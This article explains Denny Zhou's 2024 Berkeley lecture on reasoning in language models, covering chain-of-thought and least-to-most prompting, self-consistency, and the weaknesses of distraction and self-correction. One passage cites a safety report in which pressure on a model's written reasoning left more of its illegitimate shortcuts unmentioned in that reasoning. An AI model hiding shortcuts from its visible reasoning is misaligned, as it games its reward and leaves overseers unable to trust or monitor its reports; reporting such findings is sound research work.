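# Denny Zhou's 2024 Berkeley lecture on reasoning in large language models

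## The lecture of September 2024 and its definition of reasoning

On 9 September 2024, Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a guest lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on reasoning in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His slides were titled "LLM Reasoning: Key Ideas and Limitations". Zhou's central claim was that a model answers hard questions better when it first writes out the steps that lead to the answer. Most of the lecture covered ways to get a model to write such steps, and the last part covered three weaknesses that remained.

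### The speaker and the course

According to his speaker biography for *CS25*, a Stanford seminar where he spoke in 2025, Zhou founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, and the team created techniques behind the reasoning abilities of Google's Gemini models. On his own web page, Zhou says the team aims to solve artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) by building language models that reason and so generalize perfectly. The publication list on that page shows that much of his work in 2004 and 2005 was on semi-supervised learning, a family of methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The lecture opens with the same problem of how to learn from very little data.

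Zhou's lecture was the first session of a course on LLM agents, programs in which a language model plans and acts by using tools, searching the web or working with other agents. Berkeley professor Dawn Song led the course with Xinyun Chen, her former student and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Both had written two papers with Zhou in 2020. They taught the course on campus and free online. *LLM Agents MOOC* (2024), a write-up by someone who took it, lists twelve lectures, each with a quiz, along with three lab assignments and a hackathon.

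Coconote's *Exploring Large Language Model Agents* (2024), a set of notes dated the day after the lecture, puts the audience at over 400 students on campus and nearly 5,000 online. These figures are rough at best, since the notes also get Dawn Song's name wrong, giving it as "Donan". Interest seems to have grown afterwards. When a later course on agents opened in September 2025, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025), the newsletter of the research centre Berkeley RDI, reported a community of over 25,000 learners.

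Song spoke first, with an overview of the field. *Lecture 01*, a learner's notes on the session, lists the challenges she named for putting agents to use. The first is reasoning and planning, because agents tend to make mistakes on complex tasks. Another is safety and privacy, because models are open to adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make them misbehave), can emit harmful messages and can leak private data. The list also includes how people can control what an agent does. ACTION, a research institute where Song is a co-principal investigator, had included "privacy, safety, and ethics" among the topics in its advance announcement of the course. Zhou's slides cover only the first of these challenges, and they deal only with capability, meaning what models get right, what they get wrong and how to raise their scores.

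### Language models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model predicts how a text goes on. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make a vast body of real text as probable as possible. To answer a question, the model picks a next token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text, which is why writing out steps can change the answer.

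The slides compare training a language model to training a parrot to mimic human language. The comparison fairly describes the training goal, because the formula rewards only a likely continuation, not truth or logic. It describes the resulting model less well. A parrot repeats phrases it has heard, while a language model assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody has written before, and a large one can pick up a pattern that first appears in the question itself.

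Users use this through the prompt, the text they give the model. A few-shot prompt has a few worked examples before the question, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters, so the examples don't affect the answer to the next user's question. In fine-tuning, developers do change the parameters, by training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as mathematics problems with written solutions.

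### From a "little expectation" to the last letters

The lecture's argument starts from what the slides call a "little expectation" for AI, that it should learn from just a few examples, as people usually do. Zhou had applied the same standard in a talk at Harvard in September 2023, where he set aside forecasts of superintelligence within five or ten years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Google DeepMind Researcher Discusses Emergence of Reasoning in AI* (2023). He said that he just wanted to see a self-driving car in ten years and could not imagine even that, because developers would have to collect data city by city, whereas a person who can drive in one city can drive in another.

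The modest hope and the large doubt both rest on the observation that people apply a skill to new cases, while the machine learning Zhou had in view did not. This observation is easier to defend than the doubt about pace. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot.

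Machine learning had fallen short of the little expectation. A standard system is trained on a great many inputs, each labelled with the right output, and fits a function from inputs to outputs. Researchers found many ways to use fewer labels, including Zhou's semi-supervised methods, but a person shown two or three examples still did better. In his slides, Zhou names reasoning as the missing part. According to Coconote's notes, he argues that people can learn from few examples because they reason, and that data statistics alone do not explain this ability. He then supports this claim about people with an example about machines.

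The example is a toy task, last-letter concatenation, which joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Elon Musk" gives "nk". Most people would guess the rule from a case or two. According to the slides, a model given a few-shot prompt that pairs each name with only its answer gets "Barack Obama" wrong. The right output is "ka".

The next prompt changes only the worked example, which now shows the steps before the answer: the last letter of "Elon" is "n", the last letter of "Musk" is "k", and joining "n" and "k" gives "nk". The model follows the same form, writing that "Barack" ends in "k" and "Obama" in "a", and joining them into "ka". According to the slides, one such example is enough for 100% accuracy on the task. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting.

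Writing out the steps makes the task easier because a language model predicts one token at a time. A model that gives only the answer must find both letters and join them before it writes anything. Its input also doesn't show individual letters, since tokens typically stand for whole words or parts of words. When the model writes the steps, it predicts each letter separately, and by the time it reaches the answer, it only has to copy the two letters from the text.

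The jump to 100% is weak evidence of how far written steps help on an ordinary question, because Zhou picked the task for its difficulty to models. In *Large Language Model Reasoning*, a talk he gave at Stanford in April 2025, he recalled that he had first tried joining first letters. The large models did that quite well, because the web is full of initials. He then switched to last letters, and all the models failed.

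The story about initials also complicates the comparison with human learners. A model can manage with one example only after it has been trained on an enormous amount of text, and that text determines which tasks look easy. Berkeley RDI's summary of a 2025 lecture puts this first stage of training at more than ten trillion tokens. A person can learn to take the last letter of a word after reading far less. The toy task does establish a narrower point, that the same model, with the same parameters, can fail or succeed depending on whether its one example shows the steps.

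### Reasoning as intermediate steps

Based on this example, Zhou's working definition of reasoning is the text a model generates between the question and its final answer. *LLM Agents MOOC* describes the lecture's common theme as the idea that intermediate steps help, whether they are introduced through training, fine-tuning or the prompt.

In *LLM Reasoning*, the slides for the Stanford talk, Zhou (2025) shows two replies to the last-letter question for "artificial intelligence", both with the correct answer, "le". He labels the reply that gives only the answer "No reasoning" and the one that spells out the letters "Reasoning". So whether a reply counts as reasoning depends only on its visible text, not on whether the answer is correct or what happens inside the network.

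Zhou's definition is easy to apply because it requires so little, but it also includes things that few people would call reasoning. Quanta Magazine describes work from 2024 by William Merrill and colleagues, who found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Those dots would count as reasoning if Zhou's definition were taken literally.

The most developed objection comes from Arizona State University. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop treating intermediate tokens as traces of thought. They accept as beyond dispute that such tokens improve performance. Their main question is whether the intermediate text leads logically to the answer, not whether the reasoning is human-like, which they find hard to define. To answer it, they need problems on which a program can check every step.

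Mazes fit the purpose because A*, a standard search algorithm, can leave a complete record of how it finds a path through one. The record is a log of changes to two lists, one of positions still to explore and one of positions already dealt with. The Arizona group trained transformers (the type of network that LLMs use) on mazes together with their A* logs and solutions, then checked the logs that the models wrote for new mazes. Whether a log was valid correlated only loosely with whether the path was correct, especially on mazes unlike those in the training data.

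The next experiment is stronger evidence against the common view that a model thinks its way to an answer. The group trained models on swapped logs, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. Accuracy held up, and in some cases rose. It dipped only when the training data mixed correct logs with swapped ones. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the logs may help because they give the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. Log length was also a poor guide to effort. When given an open space with no walls, a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long logs and failed to find the path.

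These are small models on an artificial task, and the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative results of this kind may not carry over to the newest systems. But the group found something similar in pretrained Llama and Qwen models, which are much closer to ordinary LLMs. When fine-tuned to answer questions, these models did better after training on incorrect steps than on correct ones, with correct final answers in both training sets. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view of his company's models, telling the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". As evidence, he cited the published chain of thought behind the mathematical result of May 2026, but the text OpenAI released was a rewritten summary.

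Zhou sides with neither. At Stanford he said of the dispute over whether language models can reason, "I never joined those debates", because without a definition he had no idea what they were about. Discussing the last-letter example, he mentioned that some people find intermediate steps natural, "just like humans", and told researchers to keep in mind that the models "are just probabilistic models". Later in the talk he said, "They are not humans." He also said, "You don't have to compare with humans", but there he was explaining self-consistency, a method that samples several responses and keeps the most frequent answer. He meant that probability theory is enough to understand why the method works.

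Zhou does not keep to this position everywhere. In the 2025 slides he also refers to a "human-like reasoning process" that emerges from generating one token after another, and he motivates the 2024 lecture entirely by how people learn. He uses the comparison with people to choose what to aim for, but not to define reasoning or explain his methods.

On those terms much of the Arizona case passes him by. If swapped logs raise accuracy, they are intermediate tokens that help, and Zhou's claim that reasoning beats no reasoning holds for them too. Kambhampati and colleagues even end up near him when they speculate about why the tokens work. For a task T, they suggest, there may be some additional text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

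P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

On this view, a reasoning model has learned to produce a useful A for itself. Neither the inequality nor Zhou's definition requires A to make sense to a reader.

The two sides disagree about what a user may conclude from reading the steps. The question hardly arises in the last-letter example, where the steps are short, correct and easy to check, but it does when the user cannot check the answer. The Arizona group tested people in that position and found that they were more likely to accept wrong answers when shown the intermediate text, or a summary of it, than when shown the answer alone. The text can also leave out the most important information. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small experimental training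 run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. During that run, the share of the model's illegitimate shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

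## How the methods developed from 2017 to 2024

Zhou credited other researchers with the idea of using intermediate steps. His slides start with a 2017 paper from DeepMind, followed by work at OpenAI and a project by researchers from MIT and Google. They then cover chain-of-thought prompting, which his team introduced in January 2022.

### Training on written solutions

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five possible answers and a rationale, a written explanation that works towards the answer in small steps. They trained a neural network from scratch to write the rationale first and pick an option last. The network also generated a hidden program of operations, such as division, to get the numbers right. It chose the correct option on 36.4% of the test problems. A standard network scored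 20.8%, about the same as guessing.

Both networks wrote rationales, but only one could calculate, so that gap does not measure the value of writing out steps. The new method's failure without rationales is more relevant. It failed because there were too many possible programs to search through.

Four years later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI started from models that had already learned English. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), they fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family on GSM8K, their new dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution finds the total of 8 dozen, converts it to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each.

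The OpenAI group also ran the comparison that the 2017 paper lacked. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution before its answer, and 5.2% when the group fine-tuned it to give only the answer.

GSM8K has less than a tenth as many problems as the 2017 dataset, although Zhou's slides describe it as "much larger." OpenAI improved the quality of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues complained that many of the older problems followed templates and that nobody had checked them well.

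Cobbe et al. (2021) estimated by rough extrapolation that, with fine-tuning alone, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K problems, over 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. The estimate held the training data fixed, and better data overturned it within about two years. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on synthetic problems with solutions written as Python programs. A second small model chose among its attempts.

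In the MIT and Google project, *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models do exact computation by writing their working into a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters from 31.8% to 50.7%. A model with 137 billion parameters, given only four worked examples in its prompt, rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

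Nye and colleagues explained the gain by noting that a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation on a hard problem. Zhou later co-authored a theorem that makes this point precise for serial problems. Writing out steps did not always help. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on only 374 programming tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

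### Chain-of-thought prompting and Zhou's lesson

The few-shot scratchpad prompt already included steps in its examples. Zhou's team wrote the steps in ordinary language and applied the method to a much wider range of tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight word problems with step-by-step solutions and put them in front of each test question. On GSM8K, the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of problems and paired with a verifier, a second model trained to pick out correct solutions.

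The team then tried to find out which part of the prompt did the work, using LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. Its GSM8K accuracy was 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with chain-of-thought examples. Three variations did no better than ordinary examples:

- writing only an equation before the answer (5.4%);
- writing only a row of dots, which adds tokens but no content (6.4%);
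- writing the steps after the answer (6.1%).

So for these prompted models extra tokens were not enough. The steps had to have content and come first.

Zhou drew the lecture's common theme from this history, which is that intermediate steps matter more than whether a model gets them through training, fine-tuning or prompting. If a model's examples contain steps, its responses will contain them too.

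This holds up well for the largest models, but in small ones prompting and fine-tuning give very different results. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of a GPT model with about 6.7 billion parameters from 4.0% to 2.4%. OpenAI's fine-tuned model, about the same size, did four times as well with steps as without. Wei and colleagues found that prompting helped only at around 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

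As with the maze logs, the steps and the answer are not always both right or both wrong. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) points out that a model can still answer from the question alone, and cites earlier work in which models made a mistake in the steps and then corrected it in the answer without acknowledging it. The test that placed the steps after the answer shows only that writing steps before the answer helps on average.

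### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou next discussed whether examples should also teach a strategy. Chain-of-thought prompting often failed on problems harder than its examples. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues proposed having the model split a problem into easier ones and solve them in order, with each answer available when it solves the next one.

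"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" uses this example for GSM8K: Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have together? A chain-of-thought solution goes straight to the arithmetic. The least-to-most solution first lists two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together. It then answers them in order, with 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12.

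On GSM8K as a whole, this list of questions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 only slightly, from about 61% to 62.4%. On problems that take at least five steps, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%, although the example in the prompt took only two steps.

The dramatic result came on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into actions. "Look thrice after jump", for instance, becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the hardest version, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands do. The method handles them in two stages:

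1. A first prompt, with eight examples, shows the model how to split a command. "Look around right thrice" becomes "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice".
2. A second prompt, with 14 examples, shows how to translate commands. The model translates the shortest piece first, and each translation goes into the prompt for the next piece.

With this method, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% of the commands right, compared with 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Examples without steps gave 16.7%, so steps alone didn't help on this task. The model needed the right way to divide the problem, which is a stronger requirement than Zhou's general lesson suggests.

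In his slides, Zhou credits the method with perfect generalization from 0.1% of the examples. The method actually failed 13 times, and the 0.1% counts only the 14 translation examples, against a training set of more than 15,000. More seriously, the researchers knew SCAN's small vocabulary and wrote their examples to cover all of it. A learner given a random 0.1% of the data would face a harder task. The approach also transfers poorly between types of problem. Zhou and colleagues found that examples of splitting mathematics problems did not teach a model to split common-sense questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

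Several of the same researchers then worked on CFQ, a test in which a model turns English questions about films into database queries. CFQ's vocabulary is too large for one prompt, and the meaning of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues had the model analyse the grammar of each question, then used that analysis to select 4 to 35 relevant examples. Their method reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 90.9% from a specialised system trained on all the data.

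The 1% on Zhou's slide refers to the pool of 1,000 examples, out of roughly 96,000, from which the method chose. Chain-of-thought prompting did far better on this benchmark than on SCAN. On a sample of 500 questions, it reached 87.2% with repeated sampling, while the new method reached 94.4%.

### Reasoning without worked examples

All these prompts needed someone to write or select examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google, a group that did not include Zhou, found that one sentence could replace the examples. They placed "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. They then fed the result back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer.

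Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the GSM8K score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%. The model scored 15.6% when given eight examples without reasoning steps and 48.7% when the eight examples included steps. The sentence cannot have taught the model any arithmetic, so the worked examples must have helped mostly by bringing out an ability it already had. Kojima and colleagues found no such gain on commonsense questions.

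Zhou's team looked for a way to close the remaining gap without returning to handwritten examples. The mathematician George Pólya advised people stuck on a problem to think of a related one. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023), Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, including Zhou, turned this advice into a prompt and called the method analogical prompting.

In one test problem, an airline crew of six receives three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the model must find the probability that both pilots get fish. Prompted to recall and solve three relevant problems first, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote three about drawing coloured balls or marbles without putting them back, then applied the same method to the pilots: 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

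Across several tasks and three models, the method improved on earlier prompting methods by an average of about 4 percentage points. This is smaller than the 30-point gain from "Let's think step by step", but the earlier prompts in this comparison already produced steps. The method also depends on the model having learned suitable problems. With smaller models, Yasunaga and colleagues got better results by retrieving real examples from a dataset.

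The last change in this direction was to drop the prompt instructions as well. Greedy decoding, the usual way to get a single answer, takes the most probable next token at every position. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) instead took several of the most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each one. Some of the continuations contained reasoning steps, even though the prompt hadn't asked for them.

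Zhou's slides illustrate this with the question "Was Nicolas Cage born in an even or odd year?" Cage was born in 1964, an even year. The number beside each response is the model's confidence in its answer, measured as the probability of the chosen answer token minus that of the second most likely token.

| Response | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. (greedy) | 0.117 |
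| Even | 0.207 |
| Odd | 0.198 |
| 1964, an even year. | 0.949 |
| Cage was born in 1964, an even year. | 0.978 |

The greedy response is wrong, and the model gives the bare answers "Even" and "Odd" nearly equal probability. Once it has written "1964", it gives its answer a probability close to 1. Wang and Zhou found the same pattern more widely and used the confidence score to select responses with reasoning steps. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought decoding raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 Large on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%.

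This strengthens the case that prompting reveals an ability more than it creates one, but it doesn't show where the ability comes from. The model's training text presumably included many worked solutions, so the steps may still come from human examples seen during training.

### Self-consistency

Chain-of-thought decoding changes which single response a user receives, whereas self-consistency, which Zhou's team introduced in March 2022, uses many responses. In the lecture, Zhou derived self-consistency from a mismatch between what a model's decoding produces and what the user wants.

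Write q for the question, r for a reasoning path (the intermediate steps) and a for the final answer. Greedy decoding follows one likely path to its end. Zhou described it as looking for the path and answer that are most probable together:

maximise P(r, a | q) over r and a

Strictly, greedy decoding only approximates this, because the best token at each position need not lead to the best whole text. But the user has no interest in which path the model takes. The user wants the most probable answer, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all the paths that end in it:

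maximise P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r, a | q) over a

The two can disagree. Suppose that a model can respond to the apples problem in only five ways, with these invented probabilities:

| Response | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 = 7. | 7 | 0.35 |
| Anna has 7 apples, and 5 + 7 = 12. | 12 | 0.25 |
| Twice 5 is 10, and 2 more makes 12. | 12 | 0.20 |
| Elsa has 5 and Anna has 7, which makes 12. | 12 | 0.10 |
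| Both have 7 apples, so 14. | 14 | 0.10 |

Each response begins with a different token, so greedy decoding picks "5", the most probable one, and ends with the wrong answer, 7. The three paths to the correct answer, 12, have a combined probability of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55, compared with 0.35 for 7. Greedy decoding misses the correct answer only because its probability is split among several paths.

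A real model has too many reasoning paths to add up all their probabilities, so self-consistency estimates each answer's total probability by randomly sampling responses from the model. It then picks the most common final answer, counting responses together if they reach the same answer by different paths. In the example, about 22 of 40 samples would give the answer 12, about 14 would give 7, and about 4 would give 14. The method relies on the model's own probabilities, so more samples would make it more likely to return a wrong answer if that answer had the largest total.

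In a comparison by Kojima and colleagues, self-consistency raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4% with eight chain-of-thought examples in the prompt, and from 43.0% to 70.1% with "Let's think step by step" in their place. Self-consistency therefore cut the advantage of handwritten examples from about 14 percentage points to about 4.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had come close to this method in 2021. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and, in one experiment, chose the answer by a vote among those their verifier ranked highest. Self-consistency uses no verifier, so it needs no extra training. It also avoids a weakness they found in their smaller model, whose accuracy fell when they sampled more than about 400 solutions per problem, probably because the verifier ranked some wrong solutions too highly.

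Zhou asked the audience two questions to test whether they had followed the derivation. The first was whether it is still worth sampling several times and taking the most common answer when a model answers directly, with no intermediate steps. It is not, because there are no reasoning paths to sum over. The model already assigns a probability to each answer, so one can simply choose the most probable one. For a one-token answer, greedy decoding does this.

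The second question was whether the model could write several answers in a single response, from which one would take the most common. This fails because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it may repeat them or avoid repeating them. The answers are therefore not independent samples, and their frequencies do not estimate the sum in the formula.

Counting votes also requires answers that match exactly, as numbers do. Zhou's slides include a question about which countries drink less coffee per person than Mexico, to which several good responses may name overlapping but different countries. Xinyun Chen, Zhou and colleagues proposed universal self-consistency for such questions in 2023. The model receives all its sampled responses together and selects the one most consistent with the rest. This extends voting to free-form text, but it weakens the derivation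 that justifies voting, because the model judges which responses agree instead of counting identical answers.

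## Three things the lecture said models could not do

Zhou spent the last part of the lecture on three weaknesses. Models answer less accurately when a question includes irrelevant text, they fail to correct their own mistakes, and their answers depend on the order in which a question gives its facts. Each point came from a study he wrote with Xinyun Chen, the course's co-leader, and others. The studies tested models released in 2022 and 2023, so the scores are out of date.

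### Irrelevant context

In the problem on Zhou's slide, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The problem also includes Maria's monthly rent, which is $10, and the task is to find Lucy's balance. The right answer is $76, but the model subtracts Maria's rent as well and gets $66.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, made such problems from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one prompting method could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. The sentence could be on or off the problem's topic, mention a stranger or a character's relative or neighbour, and contain a number similar in size to those in the problem or very different. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers. This gave them 58,052 problems,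 and they tested models on 4,000 of them.

With one chain-of-thought example in the prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised the score on the altered problems to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Self-consistency with 20 samples reached 88.1%. A second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, fell about half as far, from 80.0% to 68.4%.

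Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 base problems a model solved no matter which sentence they inserted. Code-davinci-002 solved 6 with chain-of-thought prompting and 45 with the best combination, least-to-most prompting with self-consistency. Sentences on the problem's topic lowered accuracy the most (to 63.1%, compared with 80.7% for off-topic sentences such as a remark about someone's shoe size). The size of the number in the inserted sentence made little difference.

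Part of the drop may come from the choice of problems. Each had already been solved with at least one prompt, so almost any change of wording could make a model lose a few lucky successes. But the researchers kept the original numbers, so their test avoids a flaw in GSM-Symbolic, another altered version of GSM8K. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) points out that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder too. Its re-analysis found that the alterations had a statistically significant effect on only 8 of 20 models.

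Distractors still impaired models' reasoning in 2025. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues generated problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that the distractors affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike the training data. Adding two distractors to problems from *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school math problems in Bangla, cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

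Models trained to reason at length do better. *DAGGER* (2026), another test in Bangla, reports losses of up to 40.7 percentage points for ordinary models with chain-of-thought prompting and 14 to 20 points for reasoning models, but the reasoning models wrote about five times as many tokens per problem.

A model's average accuracy can also stay stable while many of its individual answers change. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models statements about who stands in front of whom in a line, then added statements about unrelated people. GPT-5-mini's accuracy hardly changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. The distractors may not be the cause, since the same model was about as unstable when the researchers only reworded the statements.

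So the weakness is smaller in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, but it had not disappeared by early 2026. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Two of the tests are in Bangla, and models have had less text to learn from in Bangla than in English, so the losses may differ in size in English.

### Self-correction

On Zhou's slide, a user asks a model how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model correctly answers $75. When the user asks it to review the answer and find problems with it, the model reports a mistake and changes its answer to $37.50, which would pay for only one yogurt a day.

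Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how often review helps and how often it hurts. They prompted each model to answer a question, then to review its answer, then to answer again in the light of the review, with no outside hint at any stage. A second round repeated the last two steps. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent:

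| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Reviewing its own answers once cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions from 75.8% to 38.1%. Review sometimes corrected wrong answers, but it more often made right answers wrong. In one problem where it helped, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. GPT-3.5 first allowed for the absent guests twice, then noticed and fixed the error. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

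A request to "find problems" implies that there are some, so the researchers also tried more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Llama-2 still got much worse. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in their sample of 200. For the better models, then, the evidence that review was useless is clearer than the evidence that it was harmful.

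Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on the common-sense questions. In those experiments, the researchers compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the review as soon as the model was right. This let the model retry wrong answers without the risk of changing correct ones. When Huang and colleagues copied this set-up, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, but the method is of little use in practice because it requires having the answers already.

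"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" traced another reported gain to a poor first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly ask the model to use all of them, but the prompt to review its answer did. When the first prompt also asked for all the concepts, the model covered 81.8% of them in its first answer, and reviewing that answer lowered the figure to 75.1%.

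Another proposal, called multi-agent debate, was to have several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. With six responses (one round of debate), it reached 83.2% accuracy, while self-consistency, a plain majority vote, reached 85.3%. With nine responses (two rounds), debate reached 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. Debate did beat a single answer (76.7%), but apparently because it combined several attempts, and the discussion gave no improvement over majority voting.

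Zhou's lesson was that self-correction needs oracle feedback, meaning reliable outside information on whether an answer is right. Programming often provides it, because a programmer can write unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, used such tests when models translated functions from C++ to Python:

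1. The model writes a Python version, and the computer runs it on ten tests.
2. If a test fails, the result goes back into the prompt, in some versions with the model's own explanation of its code.
3. The model writes a new version, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. Successful repairs mostly took no more than three.

With the test results and explanations, GPT-4's score rose from 77.3% to 90.4%. When it had to judge the code without running it, it reached 78.4% at best. This task used the same tests for feedback and grading, which makes it easier than most real programming. In a second task, Chen and colleagues showed the model one of three tests and kept the other two for grading. GPT-4's score rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with test results, and to 76.4% without them. The gain without test results is small, but it means "cannot self-correct" was already too strong a summary for code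 in 2023.

In the same month as the lecture, another Google DeepMind team reported that training could teach models to correct their own answers (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*). The team first confirmed the problem on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, where asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its solutions cut accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections barely helped, because the models mostly learned to leave their first answer unchanged.

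The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems, a checker compares its answers with the known ones, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. They rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus for progress between the first attempt and the second. After this training, a second attempt gained about 4 points instead of losing about 11, an improvement of 15.6 points. In one problem, the trained model must find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answers 1, then on review replaces the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, and gets the correct answer, 3.

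The model gets no feedback when it answers a new question, so this is self-correction in the sense that Huang and colleagues had tested. It gets oracle feedback during training instead. Zhou's lesson still applies in this form, although his slides had presented oracle feedback as something a model needs while it works.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from January 2025, went further by making second attempts without being asked. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rewards for accuracy and format. As training went on, the model's responses grew longer and it began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". These second thoughts are part of the reasoning by Zhou's definition, since they come before the final answer.

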